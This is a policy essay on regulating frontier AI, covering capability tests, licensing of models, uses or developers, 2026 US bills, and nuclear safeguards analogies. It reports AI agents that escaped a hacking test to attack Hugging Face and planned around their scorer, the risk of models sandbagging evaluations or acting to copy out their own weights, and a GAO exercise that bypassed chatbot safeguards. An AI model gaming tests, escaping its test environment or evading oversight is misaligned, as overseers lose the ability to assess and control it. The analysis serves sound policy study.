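Other results slightly favoured the AI group. Its success rate at growing cells was 68.8 percent, against 55.3 percent for the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. It also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the procedures. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a reduction in a beginner's chances and an increase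 large enough to worry most regulators.

Too few people finished the core tasks for the trial to reliably detect a benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish, but only nine people did. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The main result is therefore far from proof that a model is safe.

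The trial was also easier than real life in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were simpler than the real procedures. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since newer systems and more practised users may do better.

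Even so, the trial is valuable because written tests and forecasts would have been badly misleading. Leading models already beat experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, so a regulator who had only those scores might have expected the AI group to do far better than the other group. The specialists and forecasters whom the researchers surveyed beforehand did expect this, predicting that 27 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks, five times the share that did.

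### Four chatbots and two attack scenarios

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that November, reports that two of them supplied information for attacking a crowd with explosives and the other two for attacking the electrical grid, each in under 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards activated at some point, but the investigators got past all of them using common techniques. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) adds that GAO assigned the scenarios at random and did not publish its prompts or methods.

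The investigators checked the information with experts, research and site visits, and judged the plans largely viable. But CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that one platform put roads in the wrong place and another missed high walls that would have blocked the view. GAO assembled the plans using outside sources and its own staff's experience, so it is hard to tell how much of their quality came from the chatbots.

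Anthropic objected that GAO had no baseline, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The objection is fair, though Anthropic has an interest in making it. GAO wrote that the details "were not novel" and that many were on the internet. It also claimed that AI had cut the planning from weeks or months to hours, but no investigators tried to write the same plans without AI, so the figure of weeks or months is a guess, though possibly an informed one. GAO replied to Anthropic that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work, as IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports.

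GAO agreed that four tests were too few for statistics and couldn't show which platform was safest. One failure is enough to show that safeguards on widely used products can fail, so the tests did establish that, but not how often it happens. One company reviewed the responses to more than 300 of GAO's prompts and classified about a third as refusals and another third as attempts to steer the conversation somewhere less harmful. OpenAI says that when it replayed the requests, its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, generally did better, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

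The two experiments measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Hong and colleagues removed the safety classifiers and measured how much the models' knowledge helped. GAO left the safeguards in place and tested whether an ordinary customer could get past them. A regulator needs both results, because strong safeguards are unnecessary if a model has no dangerous knowledge, and even a model with excellent safeguards is a hazard if someone steals it.

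California's definition of catastrophic risk would probably not cover what GAO found. SB 53 covers expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but not with ordinary explosives. It also covers cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, but here a human directed everything. The law excludes information that is already public "in a substantially similar form", and it is arguable whether a finished plan is substantially similar to scattered facts.

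### Why a low score may not mean a safe model

Two teams that test the same model may get different answers because the result depends on how hard they try, whereas two inspectors who weigh the same box of dynamite should agree. If a skilled team gets a model to write a working cyberattack, they have shown that it can, but a failure could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the team asked in the wrong way or gave up too soon. Errors therefore tend to make models look safer than they are. The first draft of SB 1047 dealt with this by counting what experts could draw out of a model, but no developer can test every trick that outsiders will think of after release.

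Tools cause a related problem, because customers connect models to search engines, laboratory software and programs that let the models work for days without supervision. Ansari argues that the ability of such an agent lies in these additions as much as in the model. A grade given before release may therefore be accurate at the time and wrong six months later, even if the model's parameters haven't changed. A hospital's cobalt source also changes, but it only gets weaker, and it does so at a predictable rate.

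A model may also detect that it is being tested. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had read the paper describing their test and planned around its scorer. The incident shows that a capable model can work out how it will be scored. It doesn't show that models hide dangerous abilities, because these agents were trying to raise their score. But a model that deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous skills would be rated less dangerous than it is. The problem is worse for tests of what models do unasked, because a model can pass them just by behaving well during the test.

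Written tests become less informative as models improve. Suppose a developer treats 80 percent on a set of biology questions as a warning sign, and its last three models scored 96, 97 and 97 percent. The test can no longer show whether the newest model is slightly or vastly more dangerous than the first. Scores can also rise without any gain in ability, because questions leak onto the internet and end up in training data, as GAO noted in an earlier report. That report also found a lack of evaluation standards, which makes results hard to interpret.

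SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous abilities, but it leaves them to set those thresholds themselves. A quarry has no such discretion over how its explosives are measured. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has an obvious reason to decide that the model falls just short of the next level, though developers have sometimes graded cautiously anyway.

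Having the government grade models helps only if someone can check its work. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for cyber ability and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have the necessary clearances and don't depend on AI developers for money. This would take extra time, and the threshold would presumably stay secret. The explosives industry largely wrote its own table of safe distances, but that table is public, so a neighbour who doubts a quarry's figures can read it.

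## Deciding what needs permission: the model, its uses or its developer

Even a regulator who could measure danger perfectly would have to decide whether to require a permit for the AI model, for particular uses of it, or for the company that develops it. Suppose a small firm sells the household-finance program that locked up a customer's $9,000, and the program runs on a large developer's general-purpose model. If the model needed a permit, officials would test it before release for much more serious harms than a badly chosen savings account. If the use needed one, anyone selling a program that moves customers' money would have to get permission, whichever model the program ran on. If the developer needed one, the large company would have to show how it builds and tests its systems, and the small firm would probably have no obligations to the government.

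### Checking the model before release

The best argument for licensing models is that one check protects everyone who uses the model or products built on it. If 10,000 businesses build products on the same model, the developer can fix a dangerous flaw once, before any of them gets the model. After release, each business would have to find the flaw for itself, and most don't employ anyone who could. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, it cannot take back the copies.

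A permit requirement also prevents one person from deciding alone to release a model. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* mostly warns against nuclear analogies, but it accepts a comparison between the American president, who can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company, who can decide alone to release a model that other people might use to harm millions. The harm from a model is slower and less direct, since somebody has to misuse it first.

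A check at release may come too late, however. Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a rule about release would not have covered them. Companies also use their newest models internally to build the next ones. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes early signs of this "recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up AI development. A lawmaker who worries about either problem has to require permission earlier, before a company uses a model internally or even before it trains one.

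### Checking what people use it for

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue the opposite in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They say a general-purpose technology has no fixed level of danger, because the harm depends on who uses it, where and for what. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which had large effects but took decades to spread because organisations had to reorganise their work before they got much benefit. They expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

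Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a fraudulent email. A model asked to write a polite message with a link to a document cannot detect the fraud, because the message looks the same whether the sender is a colleague or a thief. An email provider can see that the same message went to 40,000 strangers and that the link leads to a fake login page. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong downstream, with whoever has this information. They also argue that restricting AI to a few trusted companies would make society more fragile, since everyone would depend on those companies' safeguards.

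The European Union's AI Act regulates many systems according to their use. It bans a few practices outright, such as some kinds of social scoring. It imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applications and deciding who gets credit, and lighter duties to inform people about chatbots and faked images. Most other uses carry few or no duties under the Act. A simple program that ranks job applicants may therefore face stricter rules than a much more capable one that recommends films. The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, including the 10^25 FLOP presumption for the largest.

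Some harms are visible only at the point of use, so testing a model before release could not replace human review of the decisions it affects. A model may be harmless when it summarises medical notes for a doctor but could wrongly deny treatment if an insurer let it decide claims. Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework for AI law specifically addresses insurers' use of AI in approving treatment. According to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026), it would let patients find out how an AI system affected such a decision, challenge the decision and get a timely review by a qualified person.

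Rules on use do much less to stop people who are already breaking the law, since someone planning a cyberattack will not apply for a permit. Downstream defences can still catch some of them. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can refuse to produce a dangerous sequence. But the public then depends on every supplier to check its orders, and a single failure could do enormous harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing for fraud and unfair decisions, but much weaker for weapons that could kill thousands of people before anyone noticed.

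Use rules can also be expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that they can burden the economy as much as model rules or more, because the cost falls on everyone who adopts the technology. If a thorough check of one model costs $10 million, and 5,000 businesses would otherwise each spend $20,000 on checking their own use of it, the use rule costs ten times as much. (These figures are only illustrative, and the two checks would look for different things.)

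### Checking the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the largest developers. They begin by arguing that a dangerous model is hard to define. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem before answering, along with a much smaller version called o1-mini. o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, but training it almost certainly took too little computing power for the bill to cover it.

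Updating the definition might not help. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses a regulated model to discover a better design, then trains a small model on that design. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the small model inherits the regulated model's legal status, and whether the answer changes if human researchers did half the work. A rule covering every company that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research avoids these questions, because accountants already measure spending. In 2025 it would have covered perhaps five to ten American firms.

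The developer rule also reaches dangers that are not properties of any model, such as an employee who sabotages a safety system, or a company that is careless with its research secrets. The United States already supervises banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change too fast for officials to approve each one. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't want to abolish other rules, and they leave open how strict the duties should be. Their main aim, for now, is to let the government learn what is happening inside these companies before clearly dangerous abilities appear. (Ball went on to work at the White House science office, though the paper predates that job.)

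The weakness of this approach is that a cheap model can be dangerous too. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, which its draft bill builds on, is an example of the approach. Baker Botts reports that it would cover only companies that have very large models and either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. If two companies trained identical, very large models, the rules would cover one that earned $600 million a year from AI but not one that earned $400 million and spent $900 million on AI research. Few companies near the second one's size could build a leading model today, but as training gets cheaper, smaller companies will be able to build models that count as dangerous now.

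A rule for developers also does little to regulate anyone else who holds the model, including a thief. Explosives law is broader, because it requires a licence or permit both to receive explosives and to make them.

Representative Pramila Jayapal would go much further than Ball and Ramakrishnan. Her proposed National AI Charter Act would require every AI company to have a charter to operate, as national banks do, and to renew it every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, while a new authority would approve smaller ones. High-risk systems would need separate federal approval before release. Regulating developers may avoid the need to define a dangerous model, but the law must still establish who counts as a developer. The proposal does not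 define "AI company", so the term might cover a bank that trains its own fraud detector or a supermarket that predicts its sales.

### How chemical weapons law uses purpose

Hazard law can depend on a material's purpose as well as the material itself, though people who want to regulate AI by the harm it can do often assume otherwise. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, a toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons.

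Thiodiglycol shows why the drafters chose a purpose test. Manufacturers use it as a solvent in inks and dyes, but it can also be converted into mustard gas in one step. A ban would hurt ink makers, but having no controls would make it easier to produce mustard gas. Under the purpose test, a factory may hold thiodiglycol to fill orders for ink. If it needs two tonnes a year and has two hundred in storage, inspectors have good reason to doubt that the stock is all for ink.

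The Convention combines this test with lists of chemicals. The strictest list contains substances such as sarin, a nerve agent with almost no peaceful use. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these substances in total, whatever the purpose. A looser list includes phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Chlorine is not listed, since the world uses vast amounts of it to treat water and make other products, but the Convention still forbids its use as a weapon.

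Other hazard laws mix their targets in a similar way. American explosives law classifies the material, licenses the company and exempts black powder when it is used in antique muskets. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts radiotherapy machines in its top category partly because of their use. Most lawmakers working on AI haven't chosen a single target either, and these examples show that they don't have to.

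A purpose test for AI might restrict the most dangerous versions of a model to people who need them. A company that tests banks' defences might need a model with its hacking filters switched off, but a hospital that wants help reading scans does not. Executive Order 14409 is a small step in this direction. It seeks to select "trusted partners" for early access to the most advanced models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

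Purpose is harder to check with AI than with chemicals, because there is no surplus stock for an inspector to find. A security tester and a criminal may type the same request, so a regulator has to look at who the customer is. The purpose test also relies on a thing doing only what its holder intends. In July 2026, OpenAI had the legitimate purpose of measuring how well its models could hack, but the agents still attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test.

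### The American proposals of 2026

By mid-September 2026, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Several more proposals followed, some of them only outlines. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes many of the earlier ones, including Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer measures, the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act.

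| Measure | What it applies to | Harm covered | Who decides | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Models that score high enough on classified tests | Cyberattacks | Director of the National Security Agency | None, as companies take part voluntarily |
| AI Kill Switch Act | AI systems run by "covered entities" | Certain catastrophic incidents | Secretary of Homeland Security | Shutdown order once a system causes such an incident |
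| Anthropic's draft bill | Very large developers | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Court order |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers and their models | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Emergency order |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models | Unacceptable danger, judged against government standards | Secretary of Commerce | Refusal of release, or emergency halt |
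| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Dangers from advanced AI | New regulator in the Commerce Department | No release without approval |
| Senator Cantwell's framework | Mainly systems that could do catastrophic harm | Catastrophic harm, plus harmful automated decisions | Federal standards body, with independent auditors | No release before an audit |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and systems with a listed precursor ability | No particular harm needed | Congress, through the law itself | Permanent ban |
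| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | The most advanced models, graded by hazard level | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control | Federal agencies and examiners | None specified |

Almost all of these measures target some combination of the model, its uses and its developer. Anthropic's draft assigns duties according to the developer's size, but the government can stop only a particular model. In October, Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported on Senator Cantwell's framework, which requires an audit of the model before release and adds rules for uses such as insurance decisions. The Sanders–Casar ban comes closest to regulating only the model, but it would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban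 AI 'superintelligence'*).

The unsigned November framework follows the hazardous materials regimes most closely. It proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the nuclear laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires. The scheme is based on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels. This is very optimistic, since specialists took seven years to settle the scale for radioactive sources, even though they started with a reliable measure of radiation.

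The framework would also station federal examiners inside the leading companies with full access to their models, as the Pentagon stations staff in weapons factories. This may be its most useful idea, because examiners could start work before anyone has agreed on the hazard levels. But the framework does not specify what happens if an examiner judges a model dangerous and the company disagrees.

Representative Celeste Maloy took part in two of these efforts. In August she put forward her own AI bill, the ATOMIC Act, which is the subject of KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026). The name gives some idea of how common the nuclear comparison has become. In November she joined two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, in sponsoring the SAFE AI Act. (Senator Mark Warner's July framework includes a different proposal with the same name.) *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline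 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the federal rules as "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stricter ones.

The SAFE AI Act is also the first of these bills to regulate the speed of development. Hashim and colleagues report that officials could require a company to limit how fast its models' abilities grow, or how much it puts into developing them. Officials could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let them ban a company from fully automating its AI research. A permit for a finished model could not do this, because the danger lies in the process that produces the next model.

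### Who could stop a model, and how soon

The proposals set very different thresholds for government action. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, but the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only when a system causes one of the listed catastrophic incidents. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could act on an imminent risk, and could restrict a company's internal use of a model as well as its release. Under the MONITOR Act, a company could not release a model without approval, so the government would not need an emergency power to prevent a release.

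The Kill Switch Act's exception for structured testing may exempt the incident that prompted the Act. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so OpenAI could argue that the exception applies. The government could reply that the test stopped being structured when the agents left it. A clearer exception would protect testing only while its effects stay inside the test environment, a condition that is easy to check afterwards.

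Anthropic's draft makes it hardest for the government to halt a model. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington for an order, and the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending the model. Requiring a judge protects companies from an official who dislikes them or wants a favour. It also takes time, though judges can issue emergency orders quickly. In July the larger delay was in finding out whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, which a faster judge would not have shortened. The draft does try to speed up reporting by giving outside evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the kinds it lists.

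In a blog post on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed further measures: risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and government authority to block models that fail independent safety tests. He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Casar was unimpressed and repeated his call for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

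Suppose a company needs 180 days to go from one generation of models to the next, and a 90-day wait adds its full length to this. The cycle would then take 270 days, so in about three years the company would produce four generations instead of six. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could do other useful work while they waited.

Any of these powers could also fail if the wrong people hold them. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI is supposed to be independent, but officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If a president is friendly with one developer and quarrelling with another, both may doubt that their test results will be handled impartially.

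A METR staff member told California senators that private auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that let them in. As a remedy, Governor Gavin Newsom's panel of experts suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also wants state officials to be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Among the federal bills, the SAFE AI Act relies on government evaluators inside the companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent organisations.

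None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But a bill normally needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives would have to join them. President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, so the new Congress is more likely to pass narrow measures with support in both parties, such as incident reporting.

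For now the United States has a voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409. Semafor's *View* reports that the government asks companies to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release. The White House finalised the testing framework in August, after SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported plans to discuss it with the leading developers. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If so, leading companies already need something like permission, under rules the public cannot read and no court has reviewed.

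### Aircraft now, nuclear material later

Supporters of permits often propose a system for AI similar to an existing one. Amodei compares today's models with aircraft and medicines, and expects that later ones may need the kind of control that governments apply to nuclear materials. The two comparisons lead to quite different laws, because aviation and medicines laws are designed to let the public have a product once somebody has shown that it is safe enough, while nuclear materials laws are designed to keep most people from ever having it.

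Aviation is a useful guide to choosing what needs permission because its rules cover all three targets. American regulators approve an aircraft's design, the manufacturer's production system and the airline that flies it, and each approval catches different mistakes. Medicines regulators consider both the product and its use when they approve a drug for particular conditions, although doctors may prescribe it for others. Regulators could similarly permit a model for general use by the public but require more evidence before allowing it to operate a power station.

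Semafor uses early aviation to argue for patience. People were flying in the 1920s, and often dying, long before regulators and engineers knew how to make flight safe, and the rules improved because people learned from each crash. On this view, the White House could not publish a reliable test for AI because nobody has one. The argument is reasonable for accidents that people can survive and study. But as the article acknowledges, those who think AI could permanently escape human control believe its worst accident would leave nobody to learn from it.

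The nuclear half of the comparison has a longer history. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities, and that year he also praised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as a model. According to a *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval Politika published in Russian translation, he often refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency when asked how to regulate AI. Powerful AI, like nuclear technology, is hard to control, according to the essay, but the comparison is flawed because nuclear technology has fairly few uses, whereas AI is entering almost every industry.

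Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who has worked on the safety of nuclear plants, took the comparison more literally in a TIME essay in October 2023. She complained that AI companies invoked nuclear danger without accepting the kind of proof that nuclear regulators demand. Someone who wants to run a reactor has to specify what it is for and the conditions it will operate in, list the ways it could fail, and show with evidence that each is unlikely enough. The NRC's benchmark is that a reactor should suffer core damage no more than about once in 10,000 years of operation. If all 94 American power reactors were exactly at that limit, the chance of core damage somewhere in the country would be slightly less than 1 percent a year.

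No AI developer can produce a figure like this for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list everything that people will use it for. This is an argument for licensing uses, at least where a mistake could kill people. The maker of a system that only adjusts the temperature of a chemical reactor could describe its task, test it under realistic conditions and estimate how often it fails. If lawmakers demanded the same proof for general-purpose models, they would effectively ban those models for the foreseeable future. Some supporters of strict licensing may want such a ban, but they should say so.

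### What permits cost

The most obvious drawback of requiring permission is delay. If a model could help doctors diagnose a disease earlier, patients are harmed by every month it spends awaiting approval, and they never find out. Delay also matters in the competition between countries. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build advanced AI first. His company would lose a lot of money in a pause, so he is not neutral, but many officials who own no shares in an AI company have the same worry.

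Permits can also protect the companies that already have them. If complying with a licensing law costs $20 million a year, a company with $5 billion in annual revenue spends 0.4 percent of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 20 percent. The large company might even welcome the law. This is a serious objection to Jayapal's plan, under which even small companies would need a charter. It is much weaker against Anthropic's thresholds, which exempt small companies and put the burden on incumbents, including Anthropic. But thresholds give a company just below them, such as one with $490 million in AI revenue, a reason to stop growing or to split itself in two.

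Foreign models are a harder problem because an American licence does not bind a company in China. If that company publishes a model for anyone to download, an American user can run it without asking either government. After OpenAI released o1, the Chinese developer DeepSeek was among the companies that reproduced the approach behind it. Refusing permission to an American model may therefore delay a dangerous ability by only a few months. That delay can still be valuable, but mainly if defenders use it to repair software.

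A developer rule is the weakest against foreign models, because the developer may have no office, staff or money in the United States. A model rule could forbid American cloud companies from hosting an unlicensed model, but it couldn't stop someone from running it at home. A use rule is the strongest, since a bank in Ohio has to follow American banking law whether its software comes from California or Hangzhou. But it wouldn't stop criminals, who are the most likely to want an unlicensed model.

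### The record of nuclear licensing

Critics of AI licensing often point to American nuclear power as the example to avoid. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 ordered a reform of the NRC. It says that companies completed 133 of the civilian reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but that only two of those authorised after 1978 had entered commercial operation. The order blames the NRC for trying to remove small risks without counting what the country loses by not building reactors.

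That complaint has some force. NuScale applied for approval of a small reactor design at the end of 2016 and did not get its final certification until January 2023. It says it spent more than $500 million preparing the application. Officials know that they will be blamed for an accident at a plant they approved, but that hardly anyone will blame them for illnesses from pollution if utilities burn coal or gas while waiting for a reactor to be approved.

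Licensing is only part of the explanation, though. Utilities began cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, as demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. Licensing took about four years for the two reactors that did get finished, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, but building them took more than eleven years and cost over twice the original estimate. Ten months after its design was certified, NuScale's first American project collapsed because the electricity had become too expensive. Faster licensing would have helped, but it could not have made these plants cheap.

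The 2025 order gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and tells it to weigh the benefits of nuclear power as well as the risks. But Guerra and Khlaaf, who assess several attempts to fast-track nuclear projects, doubt that the added risks of faster approval are justified when the electricity is meant for AI companies instead of the public.

An AI licensing office would also need a deadline, but one much shorter than 18 months, since a developer might replace a model before a review that long was finished. The SAFE AI Act draft has a similar problem because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the power to order an emergency halt would begin almost immediately.

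The law would also have to specify what happens when the office misses its deadline. Automatic approval might be tolerable for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the government could still order the company to switch it off. For a model that anyone can download, the developer should have to wait for an answer, because the government could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

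## Storing, securing and counting: where AI differs from a material

A permit to hold plutonium is useful because inspectors can later check that the plutonium is still there. A permit to hold an AI model would need a similar check on its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But a thief can copy the weights and leave the originals in place, so the methods inspectors use for nuclear material mostly fail. Many people propose counting computer chips instead, and some would also keep the research secret, as the United States did with atomic bomb research.

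### How nuclear inspectors balance the books

The IAEA grades radioactive sources and also inspects nuclear sites to detect anyone diverting material from peaceful uses to weapons. In 2024 its inspectors worked under agreements with 190 countries and made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. Their basic method is accounting, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, supported by containment and surveillance measures such as seals and cameras.

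Each country declares its material, and the operator of each plant records what comes in and goes out. From time to time the operator measures everything on site, and inspectors verify the result. The safeguards glossary of the IAEA defines "material unaccounted for" as

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the measured stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the measured stock at the end. The part in brackets is what the books predict. If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 110 kg, the books predict 510 kg. If the operator then finds only 507 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

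If a plant handles material in countable pieces, such as fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero, and inspectors investigate any that they find. Some difference is normal at plants that handle powders and liquids, because measurements are imprecise. A plant that processed 8,000 kg a year and measured it to within 0.1 percent could show a difference of 8 kg without any theft.

Eight kilograms is also the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This figure allows for manufacturing losses, so it differs from the critical mass, the least that can sustain a chain reaction. For highly enriched uranium, the significant quantity is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. Thefts of about 150 grams a week would add up to 8 kg of plutonium in a year. The glossary lists ways to hide such a theft, including false records, dummy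 fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another plant during inspections.

Inspectors also consider how quickly a thief could use the material. The IAEA estimates that plutonium metal could be made into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, plutonium in used reactor fuel in one to three months, and low-enriched uranium in three to twelve months. For highly enriched uranium, it aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity within one month (IAEA, 2026).

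All of this depends on inspectors having access. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, or about ten significant quantities, on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began attacking its nuclear sites. The agency withdrew its inspectors that month, and a year later it could not say what the stockpile's size or location was. Satellite images had shown vehicles near a tunnel where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but such images can't be used to measure how much is there. An EU statement noted with grave concern that inspectors could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material at several Iranian facilities.

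Even so, the agency knows roughly how much uranium it lost track of. Iran could add to the stock only by enriching more, which takes centrifuges, electricity and time.

### A theft that leaves everything in place

A developer might have one copy of the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on training. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights take up 800 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. A thief could copy them in about 11 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

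An inspector who then applied the IAEA's formula would count one copy at the beginning, none received, none shipped and one at the end. The material unaccounted for would be zero, although the thief now had the whole model. The drive would weigh the same as an empty one and emit no radiation, so a border guard with a radiation detector would find nothing. The thief could run the weights as soon as they were on suitable chips, without spending weeks converting them into a usable form.

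A stolen cobalt source can only be in one place and gets weaker every year, but a thief with an AI model could sell copies to 20 buyers and keep one, all as capable as the original. Recovery is also nearly useless for a model, because anyone who still has a copy can make more. If the authorities get 99.9 percent of 100,000 copies deleted, 100 remain, whereas if police recover 99.9 percent of 8 kg of stolen plutonium, the thief has 8 grams left, far too little for a bomb.

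Seals and cameras back up the accounts for plutonium, but accounts would not reveal that weights had been copied, so protecting weights depends entirely on physical and computer security. A developer can keep the weights on a few machines, restrict who may use them and limit how fast data can leave. If those machines could send out only 1 megabit per second, copying the 800 gigabytes would take 74 days, giving security staff a reasonable chance of noticing. But even one complete failure would be too many, whereas inspectors might still prevent a bomb if a plant lost several hundred grams of plutonium before anyone noticed. Security staff may also have to guard against the model itself acting to get out.

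### Models that anyone can download

Guarding a model's weights achieves nothing if the developer publishes them. In their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out that very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. Users can also cheaply remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on data of their choice.

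The time a government gains by guarding closed models depends on how far open models lag behind them. Klyman and Piliero wrote in September 2024 that many models only one generation behind the leaders were free to download. That estimate may no longer hold, because a generation is not a fixed length of time and the gap changes whenever either side releases a strong model. In one case, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, its competitor to OpenAI's o1, in January 2025, about four months after the preview of o1.

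Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and an open model matches it in July. Perfect security at the first developer then delays wider access by six months. That may be long enough to repair important software. But if the danger is a new pathogen and a vaccine takes a year to develop and produce, the public would be exposed for at least six months before the vaccine was ready.

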